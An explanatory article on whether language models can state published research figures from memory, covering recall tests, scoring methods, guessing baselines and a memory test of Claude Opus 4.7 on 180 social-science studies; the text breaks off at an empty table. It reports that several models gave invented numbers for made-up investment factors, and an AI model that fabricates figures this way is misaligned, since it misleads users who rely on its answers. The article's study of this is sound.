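# Can language models recall the numerical results of published research?

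## What a recall-only test is

A recall-only test measures which results of published research a language model can state from memory. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The tester names a study and asks for its result, and the model has to answer without the paper, the data, a search engine or a way to run code.

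In 2020, Beigel and colleagues published a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir. A tester could ask whether fewer Covid-19 patients died within 28 days on remdesivir than on standard care, and what the odds ratio was. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues, 2024) lists 59 deaths among 541 patients on the drug and 77 among 521 in the comparison group. The odds of dying on remdesivir were therefore 0.71 times the odds without it.

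A model can get some parts of the answer to that question right and others wrong. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested memory of 180 studies with a prompt that covers the parts one by one. They asked whether the model knew the paper (yes, uncertain or no), then for the main finding, the direction of the effect, the test statistic, the sample size and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The direction is only whether a result is positive, negative or null. The figure is the specific number, such as the odds ratio here, or a percentage or monthly return in other studies. Asked about the remdesivir trial, a model might correctly answer that it knows the paper, that fewer patients died on the drug and that 1,062 patients took part, but wrongly give the odds ratio as 0.55.

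### How a model can hold facts without holding the text

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word. After training, the model keeps the parameters but not the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent model whose 8 billion parameters take up about 32 gigabytes and whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. The text is more than 200 times the size of the model, so the parameters cannot store most of it word for word.

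Morris and colleagues measured how much small models can store by training them on random strings of bits, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorized. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for larger models than they tested (their largest had 1.5 billion parameters), a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes.

A model can answer a question correctly without having memorized the answer. Morris and colleagues distinguish memorization, which is information about particular training texts, from generalization, which is what a model has learned about the process that produced those texts. For example, a model that gives the correct 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have either memorized them or calculated them.

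A model can work out much less about a research result by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. General knowledge may narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025, but that leaves about 500 possibilities, so the model must have stored about nine bits to pick the right one. Similarly, a model that knows about antivirals might infer that remdesivir has a modest benefit, but it couldn't use pharmacology to work out that there were 59 deaths rather than 52.

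Models also tend to learn that something exists before they learn its details. For about three years, Li and a few peers asked new models about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly described the contest as real but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen genuine titles from the 2023 edition. A wrong odds ratio for a real trial looks a lot like GPT-4o's answer.

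A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. One date is often not enough. Anthropic's *models overview* gives both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Opus 4.7, both are January 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests models to find where their financial knowledge ends, also arrived at February 2025 for Haiku 4.5.

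A model's reliable knowledge can end well before its official cutoff date. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the model's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. The model's own answer was September 2021, so asking a model is a poor way to find its cutoff.

### Four tasks that people confuse

"The model got the result of the trial right" can describe four quite different achievements.

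| Task | What the model has to work with | What a correct figure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The name of the study and a question | The parameters hold the figure, or a guess landed close to it |
| Extraction | The published paper | The model can find a number and match it to the right group, outcome and date |
| Recomputation | The study's data and the claim to check | The model can run a suitable analysis, and the published result follows from the data |
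| Prediction | A description of a study whose result it cannot have read | General knowledge of the field is enough to anticipate the result |

Language models can make errors when extracting results even from text they have been given. Yun and colleagues gave GPT-4, then a leading model, the abstracts and results sections of 110 clinical trials. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, it had to return four counts, and it got all four right in 65.5% of cases. For outcomes on a scale, it had to return six values, and it got all six right in 48.7%. Some of its errors were numbers that appeared nowhere in the report; others were numbers from the wrong group or the wrong point in time. Newer models have not eliminated the problem. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) tested mid-sized open models on 90 papers about intercropping (growing crops together in one field),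 and the resulting datasets were still imperfect.

Holtdirk and colleagues mainly study recomputation, also called reanalysis. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper and the data, told it not to copy any printed statistic, and had it write and run its own code. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of studies and came very close to the original effect size in 24%. On a subset of 82 studies, the model came that close in 40%, compared with 28% for human reanalysts. A short claim such as "X increases Y" permits several defensible analyses, so a mismatch in recomputation is not necessarily a mistake, whereas a recalled answer can be checked against a single printed number.

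Prediction tests need studies that are new to the model. *SciPredict* (2026) has 405 prediction tasks from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. It is hard to be sure that the model has not read the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated training cutoff does not guarantee this, because developers do not publish cutoff dates with test contamination in mind. Using studies published after the model's release is safer, but even this fails if the developer later adds news to the instructions that accompany every conversation.

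A recall question can also unintentionally become a prediction question. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly US economic statistics up to 2027. The model's training cutoff was in 2024, and it gave forecasts for the later quarters. Crane and colleagues use "recall" only for quantities that were presumably in the training data, and distinguish it from "retrieval", where the model can use a search engine and reference documents.

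### Effect sizes, tolerance and abstention

Studies report results in all sorts of units, so testers often convert them to a common effect size, a number that says how large a difference or relationship is. Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), is a common choice in psychology. Suppose 50 pupils learn with a new method and average 75 points on a test, 50 others learn with the old method and average 70, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10. Then

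d = (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5

Many papers print a test statistic and leave d out. For these pupils the paper might report t = 2.5 with 98 degrees of freedom (100 pupils minus the two group means). Holtdirk and colleagues convert such statistics to a correlation, r, and then to d. With the standard formulas:

r = t / √(t² + df) = 2.5 / √(6.25 + 98) ≈ 0.245

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.505

The conversion adds the extra 0.005, which is harmless. A wrong sample size causes a much larger error. If a model recalled t = 2.5 correctly but gave 50 pupils instead of the paper's 100, the converted effect size would be d ≈ 0.72.

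The tolerance is how far an answer can be from the published figure and still count as correct. Holtdirk and colleagues use a strict tolerance of 0.05 and a broad one of 0.20. For the pupils, any d from 0.45 to 0.55 is correct under the strict tolerance, which allows an error of half a test point either way. Under the broad tolerance, any d from 0.30 to 0.70 is correct, which is a difference of three to seven points. A model that answered 0.4 to every question about teaching methods would therefore pass the broad version here without remembering the study.

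Stated confidence is the model's rating of how sure it is of an answer. It may be a number from 1 to 10, as in the prompt above, or a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the accuracy of the answers.

A model abstains when it replies "unknown" or refuses instead of giving a figure. How often this happens depends heavily on the prompt. Holtdirk and colleagues tell the model to write "unknown" rather than guess. Crane and colleagues' first prompts produced many ranges and non-answers, so they added an instruction to always give a single number. A model that does not remember a result should abstain under the first prompt but give a wrong figure under the second, so error rates from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

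Leaving questions blank can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. At its low reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of them, and its median error on the rest was 15.9%. At the high setting it answered every question, and its median error rose to 20.9%, apparently because the questions it had skipped were harder. Some blanks come from a limit on output rather than from abstention. DeepSeek-Reasoner returned nothing usable for 88.8% of questions at its low setting because it had used up its text allowance before reaching an answer.

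### Why people want figures from memory

A model that could recall published results would let someone get a quick summary of the numbers on a topic without first collecting twenty papers. Statisticians might also use it to help form priors. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes which values of an unknown quantity the analyst considers plausible before looking at the data, and the analyst then uses the data to revise it. A good prior matters a lot when data are scarce, but interviewing human experts to get one is slow and expensive.

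In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) proposed asking language models instead of human experts. They called this "quantitative knowledge retrieval", though the models had no documents to search. In one experiment they asked models for priors on typical values of Cohen's d in psychology and compared them with priors from six human researchers. Most models' priors were centred on 0.2 to 0.25, and GPT-4's on about 0.5. Telling a model to play an expert in one subfield or another made no noticeable difference. Since 0.2 and 0.5 are also the conventional thresholds for a "small" and a "medium" effect, the answers may reflect a textbook convention more than the studies in the training data.

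The same work also tested models on imputation, the filling in of missing entries in a dataset. Models were given the other values in a row (age, sex, blood pressure) and had to supply the missing one. When the missing value was a category, most models did worse than a method that always filled in the column's most common value. When it was a number, some guesses were extremely far off.

Later work on priors has had mixed results. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) applied the idea to side effects in clinical trials, and found that model-supplied priors with 80% of the data did at least as well as a conventional method with all of it. A prior needs a reliable estimate of uncertainty as much as a good central value, but Hobor and colleagues found that the models' 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited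 Priors Help?*, asked models how strongly each feature of a dataset should affect the outcome. On 18 problems outside their main benchmarks, the models' central guesses improved predictions for six and worsened them for four.

Zou and Liu's clearest gain, a 5.8% cut in prediction error, came on New York housing data from after the training cutoff. The model cannot have remembered results from those data, so a prior can be useful without any recall of a published figure. Rough knowledge of what drives house prices is enough. Recalling a study's effect size is much harder, so success with priors is weak evidence that a model can do it. Work on missing data has meanwhile moved away from relying on the model's memory. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model similar, complete responses from the same survey.

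In the last use, good recall is a warning sign. If a model has already seen the answers to a test, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Selby and colleagues showed models a single row from each of 11 datasets, with the column names removed, and asked which dataset it came from. GPT-3.5 identified six and Llama 2 70B identified two. Holtdirk and colleagues had the same worry about their reanalyses, because the studies in them dated from 2009 to 2018, long before the models' cutoffs. They flagged any study for which the model could give the effect size from memory to within 0.05. If a study is not flagged, the crudest kind of copying is ruled out, but, as they point out, earlier exposure to the paper may still have helped the model understand the claim or choose the right analysis.

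## Why a correct direction does not vouch for a figure

When a model gets the direction of a result right, its figure is usually only slightly more likely to be right. For example, a model can correctly say that fewer patients died on remdesivir and still give the wrong odds ratio. Most published results point the way the researchers expected, so a model can often get the direction right without remembering the study at all.

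### Four ways to score the answers

Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, asked language models for monthly values of public statistics, such as stock returns and temperatures, and used four scores to compare the answers with the published figures:

- The share of correct signs is how often the answer and the published figure are both positive or both negative.
- The correlation, r, is how closely the answers rise and fall with the published figures. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 1 the pairs of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line.
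- The mean absolute error is the average distance between the answer and the figure, whether the answer is too high or too low.
- The share within tolerance is how often the answer counts as correct. For percentages, Kotawala's tolerance is 0.25 percentage points.

If the answers are a₁ to aₙ, the published figures are t₁ to tₙ, and ā and t̄ are their averages, then

mean absolute error = Σ|aᵢ − tᵢ| / n

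r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

A model can do well on some of these scores and poorly on others. Suppose the published figures are −1, 2 and 3, and a model answers −2, 4 and 6. All three signs are correct, and the correlation is a perfect 1, because doubling every figure doesn't affect it. But every answer is wrong, by 2 on average. The table compares these answers with two other invented sets.

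| Answers (truth: −1, 2, 3) | Correct signs | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Within 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 4, 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| −1, 2, −3 | 2 of 3 | −0.13 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2 of 3 | undefined | 1.5 | 0 of 3 |

A model that gives two of the figures exactly and reverses the sign of the other has the same mean error as the model that doubles every figure. Someone who knows nothing about the individual items and always answers 1.5 has a smaller mean error than either model.

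Real answers can also follow the overall pattern but miss the exact figures. Kotawala asked GPT-5.4 for the average temperature of the contiguous United States in 30 different months. The answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual temperatures, but only 20% were within half a degree Fahrenheit, and the mean error was 1.8 degrees. Anyone who knows that January is cold and July is hot would also get a high correlation on this test.

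A few odd answers can greatly lower a correlation. Claude Opus 4.7's correlation on the same questions was only 0.45, apparently because four of its 30 answers were departures from the long-run average (such as "+2.1") instead of temperatures. Without those four, the correlation was 0.995 and the mean error fell from 9.2 degrees to 1.1. The share of answers within half a degree rose only from 30% to 35%.

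Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for Apple's share price at the end of each month from 1990 to 2023. The answers had the price moving in the right direction 73% of the time, but they were off by 36% on average, and mostly too low. Stock splits may explain part of this. Apple has split its shares several times, and if the model gave old prices adjusted for later splits, its answers would be too low by a constant factor between splits, as in the doubling example but with a different multiplier.

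How strict a tolerance is also depends on how much the figures vary. A tolerance of 0.25 points is strict for monthly stock returns, which typically vary by about 4.5 points, but loose for the US unemployment rate, which typically moves by about 0.1 points from one month to the next.

Tuning a model to do well on one score can make it worse on another. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, a 2026 paper on simulated experiments, the researchers picked the prompt that gave the smallest mean error on individual people's responses, but that prompt made the estimates of the treatment effect less accurate.

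Kotawala therefore looks at all four scores together. A model that can recall a series should score well on all of them. A model with only a good general sense of the subject can get many signs right and reach a modest correlation, but get few exact figures right. A model that fabricates numbers may still score well on signs if most of the true values are positive.

### What a guesser gets right

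In an invented example, 85 of 100 published claims report a positive effect, and Cohen's d among those 85 is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A guesser who remembers none of the studies and answers every question with "positive, 0.4" gets the direction right for 85 claims.

The guesser gets 85 directions right. With a tolerance of 0.05, its figure counts as right when the true d is between 0.35 and 0.45. A tenth of the positive claims fall in that range, so it gets about 8.5 figures right.

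How likely is a figure to be right, once we know that the direction is? By the definition of conditional probability, it is the chance that both are right divided by the chance that the direction is right. A figure that is right normally has the right sign too, so "both right" is the same as "figure right":

P(figure right | direction right) = P(figure right) / P(direction right) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10

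Finding that the direction is correct raises the chance of a correct figure only from 8.5% to 10%. It multiplies the chance by 1 / P(direction right), which is 1.18 here. Even if the direction had only a 50% chance of being right, finding it correct would only double the chance of a correct figure.

There is an exception near zero, where a correct figure can have the wrong direction. If the true d is 0.03 and the model answers −0.01, the figure is within 0.05 but the sign is wrong. Because this can happen, the formula gives an upper limit rather than the exact chance. The difference hardly matters with a tolerance of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.20, it could affect a fifth of the positive claims in the example, though not for this guesser, who never gives a negative answer.

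The 85 is realistic. Fanelli (2010) checked 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis and found that 84% reported full or partial support for it (*"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*). The share was 70.2% in space science and 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Support for a hypothesis isn't always a positive number, since the hypothesis may be that a drug lowers blood pressure, but a guesser who always predicted support would have been correct for 84% of these papers.

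Meehl (1967) raised this problem in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, complaining that theories in psychology usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Almost all psychological variables are at least slightly related. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, 91% of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order and interest in woodworking, were statistically significant. A precise enough study will therefore nearly always find some difference, and even a worthless theory has about an even chance of having predicted its direction. Physicists typically predict a number, so better measurement narrows the range of results that would fit and makes the test harder to pass.

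Narrowing the tolerance of a recall-only test works the same way. If the tester cuts it from 0.05 to 0.025, the guesser still gets 85 directions right but only about 4.25 figures, while a model that remembers the printed numbers gets as many figures right as before.

### From a correct answer to memory

The same numbers tell us how much a correct answer should change our minds about whether the model remembers a study. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that it does. Suppose also that a model that remembers the study gets everything right, and that a model that doesn't remember it does as well as the guesser. By Bayes' theorem,

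P(remembers | direction right) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.116

P(remembers | figure right) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.085) ≈ 0.567

A correct direction moves us from 10% to 11.6%. A correct figure moves us to about 57%.

A model like this remembers some studies and guesses the rest. Its figure has a 17.7% chance of being right before we check anything, and a 20.4% chance once we know that the direction is right.

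A model may remember a study's general finding but not the number. In that case, it may get the direction of the result right from memory, but this is almost no evidence that its figure is correct.

The 57% is probably too high as well, because real effect sizes cluster instead of spreading evenly. A model that knows the typical effect in a field will more often guess close to the reported figure without remembering it. If such guesses were within tolerance 20% of the time, a correct figure would raise the chance that the model remembered the result to only 36%.

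How much a correct answer shows also depends on which literature the tester samples from. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects the data. Always guessing "positive" would be right much less often for registered reports, so a correct "positive" would raise the chance of memory from 10% to about 20%. The paper also cites a comparison in which the median effect in preregistered studies was less than half as large as in the others, so the best figure to guess would change too.

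### When the question gives the direction away

A model may be able to get the direction from the prompt. The memory test by Holtdirk and colleagues gives the name of the paper and the claim under test, then asks for the direction of the effect. If the claim is that X increases Y, a model can answer "positive" from the wording alone. The claim contains no test statistic or sample size, so the model can't get those figures from it.

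Titles can reveal the direction too. One of Fanelli's later papers, which *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* summarizes, is called "Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries". Anyone who reads that title can tell which way the trend went, but not that the share of papers supporting their main hypothesis rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007.

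A tester can avoid giving away the direction by asking "What was the effect of X on Y?" instead of stating the claim. Alternatively, the tester can reverse half of the claims, so that a model that just agrees with each one gets about half of the directions wrong. With either method, the model can still infer some directions from general knowledge, such as that a drug trial famous enough to ask about probably found a benefit.

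### Separating memory from guessing

Testers use several controls to find out how well a model would have done without remembering anything.

The simplest comparison is with a guesser that knows nothing about the individual studies, like the one above. It should always give the most common direction and, for figures, the value that falls within tolerance most often. A model that gets 85% of directions right easily beats a coin toss but may do little better than always answering "positive". Another comparison is with the same model given the claim without the title or author names. If it does just as well, naming the study didn't improve its answers.

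Questions about made-up items test whether a model invents figures. Kotawala asked about monthly returns on invented investment factors, such as the "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor", in the same words as for real ones. Any number a model gives must be an invention. Anthropic's models refused all of these questions, while models from other developers nearly always gave a number. A model that readily gives one may also be inventing figures for real items, so the fact that it answered is not evidence that it knows the figure. Even a model that passes this control can get real figures wrong, since it may recognize that a name is unfamiliar but misremember the numbers for a familiar one.

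In a shuffled-label test, the tester scores the model's answers against the wrong items. A model that guesses "positive, 0.4" for every question gets the same score as before. A model that remembers specific figures does much worse, because its answers are now compared with the results of other studies. Any accuracy that remains after shuffling comes from the general range of the answers, not from memory of particular items. In Kotawala's version, which shuffled related return series, the share of answers within tolerance was about one-nineteenth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's real score on the overall market return.

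Another control uses items from after the training cutoff. If the model does as well on them as on older items, it probably didn't need memory for the older ones. But looking only at mean error can hide signs of memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o got the direction of the S&P 500's monthly return right for 85% of months before its cutoff and 42% of those it answered afterwards, though its mean error was about the same (3.4 and 3.2 points).

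However, the 42% is 5 months out of 12, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that such small samples can't reliably distinguish memory from skill, and that researchers should not use them to reassure readers about results from before the cutoff. If there are enough items from after the cutoff to be informative, those should be the main test.

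All of these controls guard against crediting a model with memory it doesn't have, but they are much worse at proving that a figure is absent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a failed test sets only a lower bound on what a model has stored, since another prompt might produce the answer. Kotawala showed this with a small open model trained on an invented series of monthly values. In one run, the model gave the true value a higher probability than the alternatives for 29 of 30 months, but produced it for only 5 when asked for the value.

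### When the direction is worth having

A correct direction is much stronger evidence that the model remembers a study when the result is surprising. Suppose only one in ten people who hadn't read the study would predict which way it came out. Under the same assumptions as before, a correct direction then raises the chance that the model remembers the study from 10% to 53%, almost as much as a correct figure did. A tester who can only check directions should therefore choose results that went against expectations.

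Evidence from directions also adds up over many items, but slowly. A model that recalls 10 of the 100 claims and guesses the rest will get about 86.5 directions right, compared with the guesser's 85, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. It will also get about 17.7 figures right, compared with 8.5, which is unlikely to be luck. Distinguishing the two as clearly by direction would take roughly 6,000 claims. The guesser would rarely get 97 of 100 directions right, so that score would suggest that a model recalls the direction of about 80 claims, but it wouldn't show whether the model recalls the figures.

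Sometimes people need only the direction of an effect, or the order of several effects. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a 2026 *Nature* paper led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4 was predicting results rather than recalling them, and its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects even for studies that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff. But the predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to an account by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology.

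Doubling every effect does not change which of several messages a researcher would test first, because the order stays the same. It is a serious error when planning the experiment, though. A researcher needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4, but about 400 if the true effect is 0.2.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to use models only for relative information, such as which intervention works best, and warns that a model's ranking is less precise than it looks. Two interventions next to each other in the ranking may not differ in effectiveness, and only data from people can show how far apart they have to be before their order is reliable.

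Whether a direction is enough depends on the decision. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) had several models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, then recalculated the programme's effect from each model's grades. The models were given the essays, so this was not a test of recall. Every model's grades showed a positive and statistically significant effect, as the original study had, but the size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 in the original. A school would get the right answer from any of them about whether the programme helps, but could be working with less than half the original estimate when deciding whether it is worth the money.

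## Effect sizes from 180 social-science studies

Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the references and main claims of 180 social-science papers and asked what it remembered of their results. The model said it knew 14 of the papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled came within 0.20 of the published value. This is good evidence that people can't get effect sizes for ordinary papers by asking that model in that way. It is much weaker evidence about what the model has stored, partly because Holtdirk and colleagues do not report how many effect sizes the model gave.

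### Where the studies come from

The studies come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme on the credibility of social science funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Center for Open Science lists papers from the programme on whether published results can be reproduced from the same data, hold up under other reasonable analyses, and replicate in new data. The studies appeared in 62 journals. SCORE sampled them at random within strata, so most are ordinary papers rather than famous ones.

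Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, asked human analysts to reanalyze 100 SCORE studies, 84 of which are among the 180. Holtdirk and colleagues added other studies to reach 251 candidates, then dropped 61 because the data were missing or private, seven because they could not compute Cohen's d, and three for other reasons.

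Each study comes with a claim, a short plain sentence that gives one relationship and its direction but omits the sample, the statistical model and other technical details. For example, one claim that Aczel and colleagues used is that prior violent militarized conflict increases "the salience of the proliferation threat".

### What the prompt asked

The prompt covered each result part by part and instructed the model to write "unknown" rather than guess. The table lists the items on the prompt's form.

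| Item on the form | Permitted answers | Could a model fill it in without remembering the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows this specific paper | Yes, uncertain, no | Yes, if the title looks familiar |
| Main finding | A short description | Yes, by rewording the claim |
| Direction of the effect | Positive, negative, null, unknown | Yes, by reading the claim |
| Type of test statistic | z, t, F, chi-squared, r, unknown | Often, from what is usual in the field |
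| Value of the statistic | A number or unknown | Only by a lucky guess |
| Degrees of freedom and sample size | Numbers or unknown | Only by a lucky guess |
| Confidence in its recall | 1 to 10 | Yes, since it is a self-rating |

The questions about the finding, the direction and the statistic each begin "If yes". A model that answers "uncertain" to the first question can therefore skip them, and the score then misses any partial memory it has of the result. Holtdirk and colleagues call the first answer binary, though the form allows three answers, and they do not explain how they counted "uncertain".

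The direction question tests almost nothing, because the claim already states the direction. "Null" would hardly ever be correct, since the collection includes only claims that state a clear direction and SCORE took its claims from statistically significant results. Holtdirk and colleagues do not report how the model did on this question.

They also describe the number they wanted in three different ways. They say in their methods section that the model had to report the "expected effect size", and in their appendix that it had to output Cohen's d. But the prompt they print asks for a test statistic, which they would then have to convert to d.

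The wording matters because a model asked for an expected effect size could reasonably reply "about 0.4" without ever having seen the paper. The printed prompt forbids such estimates. It also makes a correct d harder to reach, because the model has to give the type of statistic, its value and the sample size, and an error in any of them can ruin the result. In nine of the runs in which models analysed the data, the model reported a rank-sum statistic of 15 as if it were a z-score from five observations, and the conversion produced a Cohen's d of about 40,000.

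It can also be unclear which number a model should recall, because papers often contain many results that bear on the same claim. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) collected 48 economics and political science papers whose tables alone held an average of 107 regression coefficients per paper (estimates of how much one variable changes with another). When a claim matched more than one result, Aczel and colleagues gave their analysts extra instructions, such as to exclude nobody from the sample, so that only one published number fitted. The memory prompt contains only the claim, so a model that correctly recalled the coefficient from the next column would get no credit.

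### How much zero correct answers can tell us

Holtdirk and colleagues report that 0% of effect sizes were correct under both tolerances, but do not say what this is a percentage of. Presumably, it is the 14 papers that the model said it knew.

Zero out of 14 is compatible with a fairly high true rate. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate p at which 14 misses in a row would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

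(1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/14) ≈ 0.23

The model could recall the effect sizes of up to 23% of the papers it says it knows and still produce this test result. If it gave a usable figure for only five papers, the limit rises to 52%. Dividing by all 180 papers lowers the limit to 2%, but then most of the "misses" are papers for which the model never claimed to know the answer.

The model probably gave few figures, either because it wrote "unknown" for most of the statistics or because it left out details that the conversion needs. A guess can easily land within 0.20 of a typical effect size. The median published effect in the studies that Aczel and colleagues used was 0.43, so someone who always answered 0.4 would often be close enough. Even if only one answer in five landed in range by luck, fourteen answers would all miss just 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). Anthropic's models also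 refused all of Kotawala's questions about made-up investment factors, which fits with a tendency to leave blanks.

If that is right, the main finding is that the model abstained when told to, not that it misremembered 14 effect sizes. The difference matters to anyone who uses such a model, because a wrong figure, unlike a blank, can mislead them.

The confidence ratings could help to settle this, but the results table omits them. A wrong figure would be more worrying with a rating of 9 than with a rating of 2, which would at least have warned the user. The ratings would still be hard to interpret, because the form asks for a single rating of the model's recall of "this paper's results". That rating would have to cover both the direction of an effect and its size, even if the model was confident only about the direction. Holtdirk and colleagues say that their GitHub repository contains all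 the analysis files needed to reproduce their results, so the ratings and individual answers may be there.

The 14 "yes" answers are also hard to interpret. The test included no made-up papers, so we don't know how often the model would claim to know a paper that doesn't exist. The model may have read many of the other 166 papers without recognizing them from the reference.

A failure on one prompt does not prove that the memory is absent. Kotawala's small model, for example, favoured the right values but rarely produced them. A more thorough test would ask more than one model for each figure in several wordings, some requiring a number and others offering the published value among close alternatives. Holtdirk and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 reanalyse the same studies, but they report the memory test only for Claude Opus 4.7.

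The researchers did not need such a thorough test because they only wanted to know whether the model could recite the published effect sizes instead of computing them. They found no sign that it could.

### The same model with the data

When Claude Opus 4.7 had the data and the paper, it did far better. It analysed each study five times, starting afresh each time. Holtdirk and colleagues averaged the five effect sizes and used the majority conclusion. Eleven studies produced no usable effect size. The rates given earlier, 80% for the same conclusion and 24% for a d within 0.05, are for the other 169. Under the broad tolerance of 0.20, 50% of the effect sizes match.

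If the model did give 14 figures from memory, this gap is too large to attribute to luck. Fourteen misses in a row would happen about 2% of the time if each attempt had a 24% chance of success, and about once in 16,000 times if each had a 50% chance. But if the model gave only two or three figures, the comparison shows very little.

The model does not seem to have succeeded by copying the published answer from the paper. The results barely changed when Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section or gave the model only the abstract. Telling the model to be sceptical of the claim or to expect it to hold up also made little difference. The effect size was within 0.05 in 28% of studies with the sceptical prompt and 24% with the supportive one.

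The 24% is low partly because the tolerance was 0.05 regardless of effect size. The model came that close for 33% of effects between 0.2 and 0.5, but only 16% of effects of 0.8 or more. A 10% error is within the tolerance when the published d is 0.3 (off by 0.03) but not when it is 1.0 (off by 0.1).

### Why human analysts get different numbers too

Aczel and colleagues recruited 457 researchers, who carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 studies, with at least five people working independently on each study. They had the data, the original paper and the claim, and chose their own methods. Other researchers then judged whether those choices were acceptable.

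Of the 396 effect sizes that could be compared with the original, 34% were within 0.05 of it and 57% were within 0.20. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, found no clear effect in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Every analyst came within 0.05 of the published effect size in only 5 of 95 studies.

To see how this can happen without anyone making a mistake, take the two groups of 50 pupils from earlier, who averaged 75 and 70 points with a standard deviation of 10. An analyst who simply compares the averages gets d = 0.5. A second analyst also has last year's test scores, and adjusts for them because they explain some of the differences between pupils. Suppose that the groups started out equal and that, within each group, the two years' scores have a correlation of 0.6. The spread that remains after the adjustment is

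10 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 8 points

The groups still differ by 5 points, but the test statistic is now larger, and so is the effect size that comes out of the standard conversion:

t = 5 / (8 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 3.13

r = 3.13 / √(3.13² + 97) ≈ 0.30

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.63

Both analyses are defensible, and both show that the new method helps by 5 points. But their effect sizes differ by 0.13, so under the strict tolerance neither would count as reproducing the other.

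Real studies leave many more choices open. For example, a claim about conflict and the proliferation threat does not specify which events count as violent conflict, how to measure the threat, which countries and years to include, or what else to adjust for. Experiments usually leave less room for choice than observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. As one would expect, the human analysts agreed with the original study more often when it was an experiment.

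Some of the differences may still be errors by the reanalysts or the original researchers. But lack of skill does not seem to be the main cause, because analysts who rated their statistical expertise more highly did not get closer to the published figures. Knowing the original study did not help much either. About 8% of the reanalyses came from people who said they were familiar with it, and their share of effect sizes within 0.05 differed from everyone else's by at most three percentage points.

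The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with an average effect size of 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original studies. Perhaps the original researchers favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the reanalysts favoured ones that gave small effects. Either way, the published figure is one of several that the data could support, and often one of the larger ones.

The table shows these results alongside the memory test. The third and fourth rows cover the 82 studies on which Holtdirk and colleagues compared the model with human analysts.

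| Who produced the result | Same conclusion | d within 0.05 | d within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
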